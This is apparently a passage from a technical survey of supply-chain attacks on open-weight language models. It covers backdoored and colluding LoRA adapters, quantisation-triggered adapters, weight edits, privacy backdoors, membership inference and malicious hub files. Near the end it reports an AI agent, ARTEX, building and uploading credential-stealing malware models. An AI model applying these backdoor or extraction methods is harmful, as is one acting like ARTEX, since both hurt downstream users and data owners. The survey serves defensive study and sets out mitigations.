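A malicious adapter doesn't change the parent model's files. For an input x, the model computes Wx from the parent's table and adds BAx from the adapter, and the backdoor is in the second term. A common check is to compare the parent's hash, a short fingerprint of a file's contents that changes if even one weight does, with the one its developer published. The hashes will match, so this check can't detect the backdoor. Hashing the adapter doesn't help much either, because it only shows that the download is the file the uploader published, and the uploader may be the attacker.

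The attacker can advertise the adapter as an upgrade, for instance to the model's reasoning in some field. *Unreal Thinking* (2026) describes this scenario and notes that copies of a reported adapter can keep circulating through mirrors, forks and direct sharing after a hub removes it.

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRATK*, argue that adapters are a more practical way to spread a backdoor than whole models, because few people would choose a stranger's model over a reputable developer's, but many will try a stranger's adapter, which is small and might improve the model they already have. They probably overstate the difference, since download counts for community-made copies suggest that many people do run strangers' whole models. Adapters are certainly numerous. Liu, Zhong and colleagues counted 1,909 on Hugging Face for Llama-2 7B alone in May 2025. *Token-Level Generalization in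 LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that public hubs host hundreds of thousands of adapters and that users often deploy them after a quick check at most.

The adapter also has to be good at its advertised task, or nobody will keep it. In the 2024 experiments, Liu, Liu and colleagues poisoned a coding adapter and a maths adapter for Llama-2 7B. The coding adapter inserted the chosen brand in 85% of relevant answers and the maths adapter in 92.5%, while the clean versions never did. All the brand figures are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 test questions, so the gap between the two adapters may be three answers. A second backdoor turned answers about a named politician negative. On a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is more positive, the scores for these answers fell from 73 to 30 with the coding adapter and from 76 to 32 with the maths adapter. Task scores hardly changed, with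 the brand-inserting coding adapter scoring 19.4% on a programming benchmark, compared with 19.8% for the clean adapter and 17.4% for the model without one.

They then removed the maths adapter's corrections to one type of layer. This cut brand insertion from 92.5% to 35% without changing the maths score. The planted behaviour and the useful skill evidently depended on partly separate weights.

*LoRATK* shows how an attacker can use that separation to work at scale. The attacker trains a backdoor adapter once, then merges it with other people's published task adapters without further training or task data. The table gives task accuracy and backdoor success for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in per cent. Backdoor success is averaged over three planted behaviours: complying with harmful requests, giving hostile answers and refusing to answer. In the refined merge, the backdoor adapter changes only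 part of the model.

| How the adapter was made | Reasoning: accuracy | Reasoning: backdoor | Coding: accuracy | Coding: backdoor | Medicine: accuracy | Medicine: backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean task adapter | 87.5 | – | 43.7 | – | 65.0 | – |
| One training run on task and backdoor data | 87.4 | 99.7 | 16.9 | 100.0 | 64.9 | 99.6 |
| Task adapter trained further on backdoor data | 41.3 | 99.8 | 10.6 | 99.9 | 23.6 | 99.7 |
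| Plain merge | 85.9 | 55.3 | 18.6 | 96.4 | 60.2 | 84.8 |
| Refined merge | 84.8 | 95.8 | 34.9 | 99.6 | 62.7 | 98.0 |

The refined merge loses fewer than three points of accuracy on reasoning and medicine but nearly nine on coding, where the other methods lose more. On a second model, Mistral-7B, the refined merge's backdoor works 83% of the time on reasoning, and coding accuracy drops from 34.3% to 19.7%. *JailbreakLoRA* describes the same difficulty in general terms: the task and the attack have little to do with each other, and training for both makes them interfere.

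A victim might not notice even a large loss in performance, because they would naturally compare the adapter with the parent model alone. Llama scored 70.4% on the reasoning tasks without an adapter, so an infected adapter that raises the score to 84.8% still looks useful. Users have to trust whoever trained the adapter and anyone who has merged or re-uploaded it since.

Researchers made all of these adapters themselves. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites an examination of public hubs that found malicious files among hundreds of thousands of hosted models. This is evidence that attackers use hubs, but it doesn't establish that any attacker has used one to spread a language-model adapter with planted behaviour. A shortage of known cases wouldn't rule this out, since a victim who never encounters the trigger has nothing to report.

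### Adapters that are harmful only together

People often attach several adapters at once, which adds their corrections:

W′ = W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

Ding (2026), in *Colluding LoRA*, trained pairs of adapters that are safe separately but make a model comply with harmful requests when loaded together. One adapter was for writing in a Shakespearean style and the other for mathematics, and each improved the model at its task. Ding tested them on instruct models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families with 2 to 8 billion weights. With either adapter alone, the models complied with none of the harmful requests in one collection. With both, they complied with 80% to 91% according to one classifier and at least 98% according to another. The attack needs no trigger in the prompt, only that both adapters are loaded.

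Those requests came from the same collection as the training examples. On a harder collection that Ding hadn't trained on, the models complied with 1% to 11% of requests with one adapter and 48% to 69% with both, according to the stricter classifier. General knowledge scores stayed within about a point of the original models' in every case.

A threshold is enough to produce this kind of effect. Suppose a harmful request produces a refusal signal of strength 10, and the model refuses whenever the signal is above 5. One adapter that subtracts 3 leaves the signal at 7, so the model still refuses, but two such adapters leave it at 4, so the model complies. Real models are more complicated, but the corrections add up in much this way, and Ding's training rewarded refusal with one adapter attached and compliance with two.

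To test whether combining any two adapters would cause the failure, Ding also paired each colluding adapter with an ordinary coding adapter. These two pairs had compliance rates of 16.4% and 4.3%, compared with 16.0% for the coding adapter alone and 5.6% for the model without adapters. The failure was therefore specific to the matched pair. The harmless coding adapter nearly tripled the compliance rate on its own, much as ordinary fine-tuning can.

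Ding concludes that a hub can't check exhaustively for collusion. A hub with 10,000 adapters could test each one, but they form almost 50 million pairs and about 167 billion groups of three. The problem is much smaller for users. A company that runs two adapters together has only one combination to test, and a standard set of harmful requests would expose this attack because it has no hidden trigger. The attacker also needs the victim to pick the right pair, though Ding suggests that the adapters' model cards could recommend using them together.

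The same weakness exists in image generators. *LoRango* (2026) reports a pair of adapters that redirected images 97.9% to 98.7% of the time when loaded together, but only 2.8% to 4.6% of the time when either was loaded alone. Extra adapters can also weaken a backdoor. In *When LoRA Betrays* (2026), stacking four adapters on an image model cut one backdoor's success rate from 99.8% to 91.6% and another's from 81.4% to 65.5%, but also lowered the quality of the adapters' legitimate output.

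### When a merge dilutes a backdoor

A merge of several derivatives of one parent W can be written as the parent plus a weighted sum of what each contributor changed:

merged = W + λ₁(W₁ − W) + λ₂(W₂ − W) + …

In a plain average of n models, every λ is 1/n, so each contributor's changes shrink to that fraction. Suppose that in the attacker's own model the trigger raises the harmful answer's score by 10, and that the normal answer would otherwise lead by 4. Averaged with one clean model, the trigger adds 5 and the harmful answer still wins. Averaged with three clean models, it adds 2.5 and the normal answer wins. If s is the strength of the planted effect and m is the normal answer's lead, the backdoor survives when

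λs > m

This treats scores as moving in proportion to the weights, which is only roughly true, and other contributors may raise or lower m. But it explains why behaviours planted in the same way can succeed at very different rates. In *LoRATK*, backdoors still worked 55% of the time on average after plain merging. The backdoor for harmful compliance worked about 98% of the time, compared with 41% for refusing to answer and 28% for hostile answers. Perhaps the model already has some tendency to comply, which would make m small.

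The person doing the merging can't just make λ small, because that also weakens the skills the merge is meant to combine. An attacker, meanwhile, can make s large. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) starts with an adapter whose backdoor is deliberately made too strong, accepting some loss of ordinary performance, and merges it with the clean adapter it is meant to imitate. The attacker controls how strong the backdoor is and how well hidden it is by adjusting the weight given to each adapter.

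In that case the attacker does the merging. *BadMerging* (2024), a study of image classifiers, covers a harder case, in which the attacker contributes one model to somebody else's merge without knowing the merging weights. Ordinary backdoors tended to fade because the merge scaled them down. When the backdoor was trained to work across a range of merging weights, one contributed model was enough to compromise the merged model, including on tasks that other people had contributed.

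The security of a merged model therefore depends on every contributor and on the person who combined the parts. That person should test the merged model as well as each part, since Ding's adapters show that harmless parts can be harmful when combined. Someone who downloads the finished merge has only the merged model to test. These results come from merges that researchers set up themselves. Merges are also rare among recorded derivatives, which limits the reach of such attacks, although the *LoRATK* attacker merges adapters before uploading them and could present the result as an ordinary adapter.

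### Edited and converted copies

An attacker with the weights can also change them directly, without any training examples. Researchers developed the technique to correct outdated facts. In simplified form, it treats one of the model's tables as a memory, in which a list of numbers k stands for a subject and the output Wk holds what the model recalls about it. To make the model recall v instead, the editor computes

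W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. An input with nothing in common with k gives the same output as before. A good edit therefore changes the model's answers about one fact and little else, which makes it hard to find with general tests.

The French company Mithril Security demonstrated an attack through a modified copy in 2023 with PoisonGPT. It edited GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, to give a false answer about who first walked on the Moon, and uploaded the copy to Hugging Face under a name that resembled EleutherAI's. The edited model performed almost the same as the original on a standard benchmark. The upload was only a demonstration, and anybody could check the planted falsehood. Li and colleagues found that weight edits have less effect on recent open models, so the method looks less threatening now than it did in 2023.

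Checking a hash works better for copies of a model than for adapters, because any edit to the weights changes the hash. A copy presented as the developer's own release should match the developer's hash. The check doesn't help with a fine-tuned or quantised copy, whose hash should differ anyway, so the user has to trust whoever uploaded it.

An attacker can also tamper with a model when it is converted from one file format to another. Hugging Face ran a service that converted older weight files to safetensors and offered the result to the model's owner as a proposed change. In 2024 the security company HiddenLayer showed that a malicious upload could take control of the converter and obtain the credentials of the account that proposed the changes. An attacker could then have offered altered weights to other repositories under a name their owners had reason to trust. This finding isn't evidence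 that anyone had exploited the weakness. The people at risk might not have thought of the conversion service as a supplier. A pure change of format keeps every number the same, so owners could have compared the numbers in the two files and treated any difference as a warning.

### Copies that misbehave once quantised

Quantisation changes nearly every number, so that comparison is no longer possible. The simplest method rounds each weight to the nearest point on a grid with spacing s:

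Q(w) = s × round(w / s)

Quantisation rounds a model's weights to a set of allowed values. If those values are 0.1 apart, any weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3. Many different full-precision models therefore round to the same quantised copy, and an attacker can look for one that behaves well even though its quantised copy behaves harmfully. Egashira and colleagues demonstrated this with language models in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024). A victim who tests the full-precision model and then quantises it creates the harmful version themselves, even with uncompromised software.

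GGUF files use more elaborate rounding, which chooses the grid separately for small blocks of weights and is harder for an attacker to plan for. Later work extended the attack to these files. Li, Zhu and colleagues describe one version that relies on unusually large weights within a block and works with several common rounding methods, including GGUF.

All of these attacks require the victim to download the attacker's whole model. Li, Zhu and colleagues removed that requirement with an attack they call QHijack-LoRA, the latest descendant of the adapter attacks. The victim takes a genuine parent from its developer, quantises it, and attaches the attacker's adapter. The model then computes with

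Q(W) + BA = W + (Q(W) − W) + BA

The middle term is the rounding error. Because the parent model is public, the attacker can compute this error in advance for several quantisation methods. The attacker then trains the adapter to answer correctly when the error is absent and to make a chosen mistake when it is present.

Li, Zhu and colleagues tried this on three tasks. A moderation adapter for Llama-3.1-8B labelled requests about prohibited subjects as safe. A finance adapter for Mistral-7B labelled bad news as neutral. A third adapter, for Qwen3-4B, called the wrong software function. The table gives the share of targeted inputs on which each adapter made the planted mistake.

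| Setting | Moderation | Finance | Function calling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 7.3% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| 4-bit, methods and settings used in training | 47.7–94.0% | 94.3–100% | 88.0–97.6% |
| 4-bit, same methods with other settings | 24.7–94.3% | 39.0–99.7% | 32.8–96.0% |
| 4-bit GGUF, not used in training | not reported | 44.0% | 55.2% |
| 8-bit, not used in training | 12.2% | 15.7% | 12.1% |

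Clean adapters made the same mistakes on at most 10% of inputs. At full precision, the infected adapters were about as accurate as the clean ones or slightly better, and the overall size of their weights was almost identical. The attack is weaker when the attacker guesses the settings wrong, and weaker still at 8 bits, where the rounding error is smaller. In one setting, the infected function-calling adapter scored only 84.9% on ordinary requests, compared with 98.8% for the clean one, a difference that a careful user might have noticed.

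This attack works when a user tests the model at full precision but deploys it at four bits. It is easy to detect by testing the four-bit version. The tester doesn't need to guess a secret trigger, because the mistake affects a whole class of ordinary inputs, and a labelled test set for that class would reveal it. Li, Zhu and colleagues propose running the same questions through the full-precision and four-bit versions and counting the answers that change from right to wrong. With 60 questions for each type of answer, their audit caught the infected adapters at least 99% of the time and wrongly rejected clean ones at most 4% of the time.

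Those results depend on the limit the user sets. For finance and function calling, the audit rejected an adapter only if more than half the answers in some group went wrong, and the researchers tested it only with the methods used in training. The attack succeeded 44% of the time on the finance GGUF copy, which could fall under that limit. A user who can measure how often a clean adapter changes its answers after quantisation could set a much lower limit.

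One possible repair, based on the arithmetic of merging, is to reduce the adapter's strength. At 75% strength, the attack's average success rate fell from 75% to 19% for the moderation adapter and from 94% to 23% for the function-calling adapter, with no real loss of accuracy. For the finance adapter, the attack still succeeded 68% of the time. Fine-tuning the adapter on the quantised parent with at most 256 trusted examples worked better, bringing all three averages below 6%. Merging the adapter into the parent before quantising was unreliable, lowering the averages to between 43% and 63%.

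### Screening by fine-tuning services

A malicious customer of a fine-tuning service might want to remove the refusals from a well-known provider's model, and an honest customer might upload a dataset that somebody else has poisoned. The provider has reason to screen for both and can do so at several points.

Before training, a provider can run every example through a classifier that detects harmful content. The provider may then reject the file, drop the flagged examples or send them to a person for review. The classifier will miss some harmful examples and flag some harmless ones. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless examples, it will flag 100 in a file of 10,000 harmless examples, so a provider that rejected any file with a flag would turn away most of its customers. Medical and security companies would be affected most, because their legitimate examples resemble harmful ones.

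After training, the provider can test the new model on harmful requests and withhold it if it complies with too many. Fraser and colleagues may have seen such a test in OpenAI's log. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists repeating safety tests among the defences against attackers who supply adapters or fine-tuning data, along with scanning adapters, signing updates and restricting what a fine-tuning interface permits. The provider can also filter the model's answers later, as with any hosted model. Researchers have shown that screening uploaded data is an incomplete defence.

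An honest customer must trust the provider's checks and the source of the data, and can observe only the finished model's outputs. People who use a product built on that model may know that a reputable company runs the model, but not what the customer trained it on. Outsiders therefore cannot easily count misuse of these services. The provider, however, has both the training file and the finished model, so it could investigate a complaint far more thoroughly than any hub could investigate an anonymous upload.

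## Private data in pre-trained and fine-tuned models

Some attackers want a model's training data rather than control over its behaviour. A pre-trained model learns mostly from public text, so a passage it repeats is often already available elsewhere. Repeating it can still do harm, because the web contains personal details that people never meant to publish. But a company's fine-tuning file may hold customer records, source code or internal documents that nobody outside the company has seen, and fine-tuning often trains on the same file several times, which can make the model more likely to memorise it.

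A fine-tuned model can also leak the data its base model was pre-trained on. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* cites 2023 work by Nasr and colleagues, who extracted pre-training data from closed models such as ChatGPT. Fine-tuning the model was one of the two methods that worked.

### Memorisation, extraction and membership inference

A model has memorised a passage if training made that passage more likely than learning from similar text alone would have. Extraction means getting the model to write the passage out. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (Wang and Li, 2025) uses a common definition, in which a sequence s is extractable if some prompt c leads the model to generate s with high probability. An extractable sequence counts as memorised fine-tuning data if it also appears in the fine-tuning set.

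In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record tries to find out whether it was in the training data. The answer alone can do harm. If a hospital fine-tunes a model only on letters about patients with HIV, anyone who confirms that a person's letter was in the training data learns that the person has HIV.

Researchers usually measure membership inference by its detection rate, the share of training records that the attack flags when it also wrongly flags 1% of other records. Random guessing gives a detection rate of 1%. The share of flags that are correct also depends on how many of the people tested are in the training data. If an attack detects 99% of training records and half the people tested are in the training data, 99% of its flags are correct. If only 100 of 100,000 are, it flags 99 of those and 999 others, so about 9% of its flags are correct. The attack is therefore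 much more useful to someone with a shortlist of likely members than to someone testing a large population with few members.

### How training affects leakage

Membership inference works poorly on pre-trained models. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) tested one of the strongest known attacks on models with 10 million to 1 billion weights. In practical settings, the attack's AUC stayed below 0.7. AUC is the probability that the attack scores a random training record higher than a random outside record, so guessing gives 0.5.

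Fine-tuned models are far more exposed than pre-trained ones to membership inference, which tests whether a passage was in a model's training data. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) fine-tuned three models on 10,000 news passages of 128 tokens each, with at most three passes through the data. They tested those passages and 10,000 others that the models had not been trained on. The table gives the share of training passages detected at two false-alarm rates.

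| Model | Full fine-tuning, 1% false alarms | LoRA, 1% | Full fine-tuning, 0.1% | LoRA, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | 82.6% | 1.5% | 33.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | 98.6% | 7.7% | 96.1% | 1.1% |
| Llama-2, 7 billion | 99.0% | 17.6% | 98.1% | 4.3% |

LoRA reduced leakage at every model size, but by less in larger models. Its protection also varied with the data. For Llama-2 with LoRA, the detection rate was 9.4% on encyclopedia text and 46.7% on a different news dataset. The researchers tested only one LoRA configuration, with rank 16.

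One pass through the data is enough to expose many records. In a smaller test with a fully fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, the detection rate was 54.1% after the first pass and 90.2% after the third. Increasing the training set from 10,000 passages to 250,000 helped only gradually.

Wang and Li studied extraction of training data. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models on scientific papers for ten passes, had each model write 1,000 texts from an almost empty prompt, and ran a plagiarism detector on the results. They also repeated each training text up to 20 times while keeping the dataset the same size. At 20 repeats, so that the model trained on each text 200 times, the detector found paraphrased training text in more than half the output of the smallest fully fine-tuned model. With LoRA, the rate stayed near zero for every repeat count and model size tested.

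LoRA therefore looks safer in their experiment than in the one by Ilić and colleagues, where leakage grew with model size, but the two experiments measure different things. A model can assign a record a noticeably higher probability without ever writing it unprompted, and an attacker who already has the record can detect the difference. Wang and Li acknowledge that stronger extraction methods might recover more.

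LoRA's settings also affect how much a model memorises. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that memorisation rises with the rank and then levels off. Wang and Li found that a larger scaling constant made a few outputs very similar to training records. Dropout, which randomly zeroes some numbers during training, reduced the similarity. Full fine-tuning had the best task scores in their main experiments, so LoRA may leak less partly because it learns less from the training data.

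### Comparing a derivative with its parent

An attacker who looks only at the fine-tuned model can mistake ordinary wording for memorised text. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model gives the words of a standard greeting an average probability of 0.5 and those of a customer's complaint 0.1, so the greeting looks more likely to be memorised. If the parent model gave them 0.5 and 0.02, fine-tuning raised only the complaint's probability. Because the parent is public, the attacker can make this comparison without training a reference model. A pre-trained model starts from random weights and has no earlier trained version to compare against, so Hayes and colleagues had to train their own reference models.

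The attack by Ilić and colleagues makes this comparison token by token. It keeps only the tokens that the derivative fails to predict as its first choice, and computes for each

d = ln p(derivative) − ln p(parent)

The score is the sum of the increases divided by the sum of the decreases, ignoring their minus signs. The next table shows the calculation for four tokens of one customer record, again with invented probabilities.

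| Token | Parent | Derivative trained on the record | d | Derivative not trained on it | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Okafor | 0.001 | 0.008 | +2.08 | 0.0015 | +0.41 |
| closed | 0.10 | 0.20 | +0.69 | 0.14 | +0.34 |
| March | 0.05 | 0.025 | −0.69 | 0.02 | −0.92 |
| unpaid | 0.02 | 0.06 | +1.10 | 0.015 | −0.29 |

If the record was in the file, the score is 3.87 / 0.69, or about 5.6. If it wasn't, the score is 0.75 / 1.21, or about 0.6. An attacker with a threshold between those values would classify the record correctly.

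The attack concentrates on the model's wrong guesses because training leaves its clearest trace there. Each training step raises the score of the correct token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. This factor is 0.05 for a token with probability 0.95 and 0.99 for a token with probability 0.01.

Detection depends heavily on how the attacker compares the derivative with its parent. When Ilić and colleagues tested GPT-2 on encyclopedia text, the derivative's loss alone detected 4.1% of training passages, a simple comparison with the parent's loss detected 5.2%, and the new score detected 66.3%. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) reports that, on a Llama model with 3 billion weights, the simple comparison raised detection from 8.8% to 35.4% for news articles but lowered it from 26.6% to 7.8% for medical instructions.

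The attacker needs the candidate text and the probability the derivative assigns to each token in it. Anyone who downloads the derivative can compute these probabilities, and some hosted services provide them.

### Parents built to expose later data

A malicious supplier can plant a privacy backdoor in a pre-trained model, altering it so that it captures or exposes the data someone later uses to fine-tune it. Like the backdoors that fine-tuning activates, a privacy backdoor takes effect only once the user fine-tunes the model.

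Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, assume an attacker who alters the parent once and later obtains the fine-tuned weights. They plant "data traps", units inside the model whose output is zero unless w · x + b is positive, where x is the input and w and b are weights. The attacker sets these weights so that very few inputs activate the unit. When one does, a training step changes the weights as follows:

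change in w = −ηg × x

change in b = −ηg

Here η is the step size and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the unit's output. Dividing the change in w by the change in b gives x, the private input. For example, if x is (0.2, 0.9) and ηg is 5, then w changes by (−1.0, −4.5) and b by −5, and the division returns (0.2, 0.9). The same step usually pushes the unit so far below zero that no later input activates it, so the captured data survives the rest of the training.

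In a language model, each trap captures only one token, so the researchers grouped traps to capture whole sentences. They recovered several questions almost word for word from a fine-tuned version of BERT, an older model they used to classify text. The traps reduced the model's accuracy, and a trap that failed to shut could ruin the training run. The experiments covered only full fine-tuning. LoRA freezes the parent's weights, so a trap stored in them would record nothing, and an attacker would need another design.

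An attacker who can only query the finished model learns less with this method. With query access alone, Feng and Tramèr could determine with certainty whether one chosen record was in the training data, but they reconstructed whole inputs only from a simple image model.

In a separate paper with the same main title, *Privacy Backdoors*, Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) assume an attacker who has a list of records and can query the fine-tuned model for probabilities. The attacker trains the parent model to memorise every record on the list. When a company fine-tunes that parent, the listed records that are also in the company's data stay memorised while the model's memory of the others fades, so the attacker can more easily tell the two groups apart.

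The test used a model with 125 million weights and personal records that each appeared ten times in the fine-tuning data. The detection rate rose from 4.9% with a clean parent to 87.4% with the altered one, and the model's ordinary performance did not change. For similar records that the attacker had not prepared, the rate reached 66.4%. LoRA cut the rate for prepared records to 32.6%, still far above the 2.0% for LoRA on a clean parent. LoRA training on a four-bit parent cut the rate to 4.9% but somewhat reduced performance.

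*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* describes how the supplier of a parent model can extract user queries from a company's fine-tuning data using only the text that the fine-tuned model writes. The supplier trains the parent to respond to a secret instruction by repeating, from its training data, a user query that starts with a given word. After the company fine-tunes the model, the same instruction makes it repeat the company's queries instead of the supplier's.

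The researchers tested this attack on four models with 3 to 32 billion weights, each fine-tuned on 5,000 examples. Without knowing anything about the company's data, they recovered up to 76.3% of the queries word for word. When they knew every opening word and how many queries began with it, they recovered up to 94.9%. The attack recovers only the queries, not the answers, but in a customer service model the queries are messages written by customers.

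Extracting the queries also takes many requests. The 94.9% result required 200 outputs for every query in the file, or about a million in total. The more realistic version generated 2,000 outputs for each opening word that passed a first check, so a list of 50 words could take 100,000. The operator of a small service might well notice that many requests. Derivatives of a clean parent can leak queries too. In one comparison on a model with 7 billion weights, the same instruction recovered 9.1% of queries from a derivative of a clean parent and 39.6% from a derivative of the altered one.

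Using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning made little difference here. For one parent model, the average match between the fine-tuned model's outputs and real queries was 30.6% with LoRA and 29.8% with full fine-tuning. For another, it was 40.0% with LoRA and 43.3% with full fine-tuning. A company that relies on LoRA to protect its data therefore still has to trust the parent model's supplier.

### Defences and their costs

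The easiest defence against query theft is to compute the loss only on the answers. The Hugging Face training library used in the experiments included the queries in the loss by default. Excluding them reduced the average match from 29.8% to 5.2%, but this does not protect confidential material in the answers.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list removing duplicates and personal data among the standard defences. Wang and Li's results support removing duplicates before full fine-tuning, since repetition made extraction much easier. Differently worded notes about the same customer are harder to find than exact copies. Filters for personal data miss some of it, and they can miss secret source code, which may not contain any. Removing names and addresses can also harm a model that needs to learn how to handle them. But nobody can extract a detail that was never in the training file, whatever access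 they have.

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the finished model. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let S be any set of possible models. A training method is differentially private if

Pr[training on D gives a model in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[training on D′ gives a model in S] + δ

The number ε is called the privacy budget, and smaller values give stronger privacy. The number δ is a tiny allowance for the privacy guarantee to fail. The usual training method, DP-SGD, shrinks each example's gradient if it exceeds a set length, then adds random noise before each update.

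Under differential privacy, a membership inference attack's detection rate can't exceed e^ε times its false-alarm rate, plus δ. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the cap is about 2.7% if ε is 1 and about 55% if ε is 4. If ε is 8, the formula gives a number far above 100%, so it sets no useful limit. The guarantee applies to one record at a time, so a customer with 20 records in the training data gets much weaker protection.

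Some developers accept privacy budgets above 8 because they assume that real attackers learn much less than the privacy guarantee allows. Feng and Tramèr show that this assumption is unsafe when the pre-trained model is untrusted. They altered a pre-trained image model so that an attacker who saw only the fine-tuned version learned nearly as much as the guarantee allowed.

DP-SGD can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. In a test on 5,000 mathematics problems, *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* reports that DP-SGD with ε at 4 cut the average match from 50.9% to 0.9%, but accuracy fell from 14.0% to 1.2%. With ε at 100, the match was still only 1.3%, and accuracy was 4.6%. Training took about one and a half times as much memory and time. Even ε at 100, which gives almost no formal privacy guarantee, stopped this attack, but unlike the data traps, the attack was not designed to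 exploit the weak point in DP-SGD. The accuracy results come from one small dataset. Noise generally does less damage when there are more examples, so a company with a larger dataset might lose less accuracy.

A company can also restrict access to the finished model. Keeping the weights private prevents the reconstruction that Feng and Tramèr demonstrated on BERT, and withholding token probabilities blocks the form of comparison with the parent that Ilić and colleagues used. Revealing only the five most likely tokens is a weaker measure that lowered the detection rate with the altered parent from 87.4% to 44.8%. Wen and colleagues note that users can sometimes work out the full probabilities through repeated queries. Restricting probabilities also affects honest customers, who may use them to judge how confident a model is. None of these restrictions stops an attack that uses only the model's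 text output, though limiting the number of requests would slow it down.

### When sharing an adapter means sharing data

Anyone who publishes an adapter gives up all control over access to it. A downloader can run the parent model with and without the adapter and compare the two offline, as often as they like. This kind of comparison produced the detection rates of 9.4% to 46.7% for Llama-2 with LoRA.

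Even a small adapter can have room for much of its training text, so its size is no reassurance that private data is safe. The 8-megabyte adapter described earlier is larger than the text that Ilić and colleagues trained on, which was 10,000 passages of 128 tokens, or roughly 5 megabytes of English. This doesn't mean that the adapter contains the text.

*Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) tested LoRA in federated learning, where organisations train a model together by exchanging weight updates instead of their records. When the training data were medical records, LoRA reduced memorisation by a factor of up to ten compared with full fine-tuning, with negligible loss of accuracy. Some memorisation remained, and the reduction was much larger for Llama 2 than for Mistral.

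Sharing an adapter amounts to sharing data if a recipient could use it to recover or confirm something the owner is not allowed to disclose. The risk is greatest when the fine-tuning data repeats records, when the pre-trained model came from an untrusted supplier, or when a person's presence in the data is itself a secret, as with the HIV letters. The risk is small for an adapter trained on published manuals.

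In less obvious cases, the owner can hold back some similar records before training and run the parent comparison on both groups. If a threshold that flags 1% of the held-back records flags 17% of the training records, the adapter reveals whether a record was used in training, and the owner should keep it as confidential as the training file. A result near 1% is weaker evidence because it rules out only the attack the owner tried.

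## Malicious files and false names on model hubs

A malicious model file can also run a program of the attacker's choosing on the computer that loads it, often before the model produces any output. The backdoored models and adapters described so far cause harm through their output, so someone has to use them first. The malicious program usually has the same access as the person or service that loaded the file, which may include passwords, customer records and other machines on the network. Testing the model's answers doesn't protect against this, because the tester has to load the file first. A file that passes every malware scan may still contain a backdoored model.

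### How loading a model can run code

Many models made with PyTorch, a widely used library for training and running them, come in pickle files. Pickle is Python's built-in format for storing objects, and a pickle file is a list of instructions rather than plain data. The loading program follows the instructions in order, looking up functions by name, collecting values and calling the functions with those values. Normally these functions rebuild tables of weights, but a malicious file can use the same kind of instruction to call a function that runs operating system commands.

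In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) found pickle files in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM published some of the 929, so users can't avoid the format just by sticking to well-known developers.

One defence is a restricted loader, which calls only functions on an approved list and so also rejects harmless models that need other functions. Qin and colleagues report that one such loader, PickleBall, failed on 51 of 252 harmless models, and a developer whose model won't load has a reason to switch the protection off. Hugging Face scans pickle files for dangerous functions, but attackers can get past the scanner. In early 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models that the scanner had not flagged. According to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025),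 they seem to have gone unnoticed for more than eight months.

Attackers can also put malicious code in a repository's custom Python files. Developers may supply such files to define a model design that the loading library doesn't include, and the configuration file refers to them. Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for running language models, will run the code in these files if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` setting.

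The chat template can be a third route. Developers usually write these templates in Jinja, a language for filling in text. A malicious template may be able to call Python functions unless the software runs it in a restricted environment, called a sandbox. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT GGUF 101* warns about this risk in GGUF files, but JFrog, another security company, knows of only one public case in which loading a GGUF file could run code this way. It affected versions of the llama-cpp-python library before 0.2.72, but not other GGUF programs such as Ollama.

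ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's investigation of a fake model from November 2026 that used all three routes. The attacker presented the repository as a tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B, but its files contained a program that steals passwords and access keys from servers. The configuration file pointed to the attacker's Python code, two pickle files contained the same program, and the chat template included code meant to escape its sandbox. PyTorch has blocked such pickle files by default since version 2.6, and the sandbox in Transformers stops the template. Neither defence protects a user who has turned on `trust_remote_code`, because the custom code runs before the library reads any weights.

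Five hours later, the same account published a second model. It contained no weights, so a scanner that looks for dangerous pickle files had nothing to find, and Hugging Face showed no warning. JFrog is highly confident that an AI agent called ARTEX built and uploaded both models. When the agent tested the first model on its own machine, it sent its own keys to a public repository. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of other victims.

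### What safetensors prevents

A safetensors file contains no instructions for calling functions, so loading it does not run code in the way that loading a pickle file can. A developer who publishes only safetensors files therefore removes the most direct way for a weight file to run code on a user's machine. Qin and colleagues also classify GGUF as a data-only format.

Safetensors doesn't protect against weights that make a model behave harmfully. A backdoored model, or one whose refusals someone has removed, can be stored in a valid safetensors file. The format also covers only the weights, so it would not have stopped the fake Llama's custom code from running, nor would it stop a script that the model card tells the user to run.

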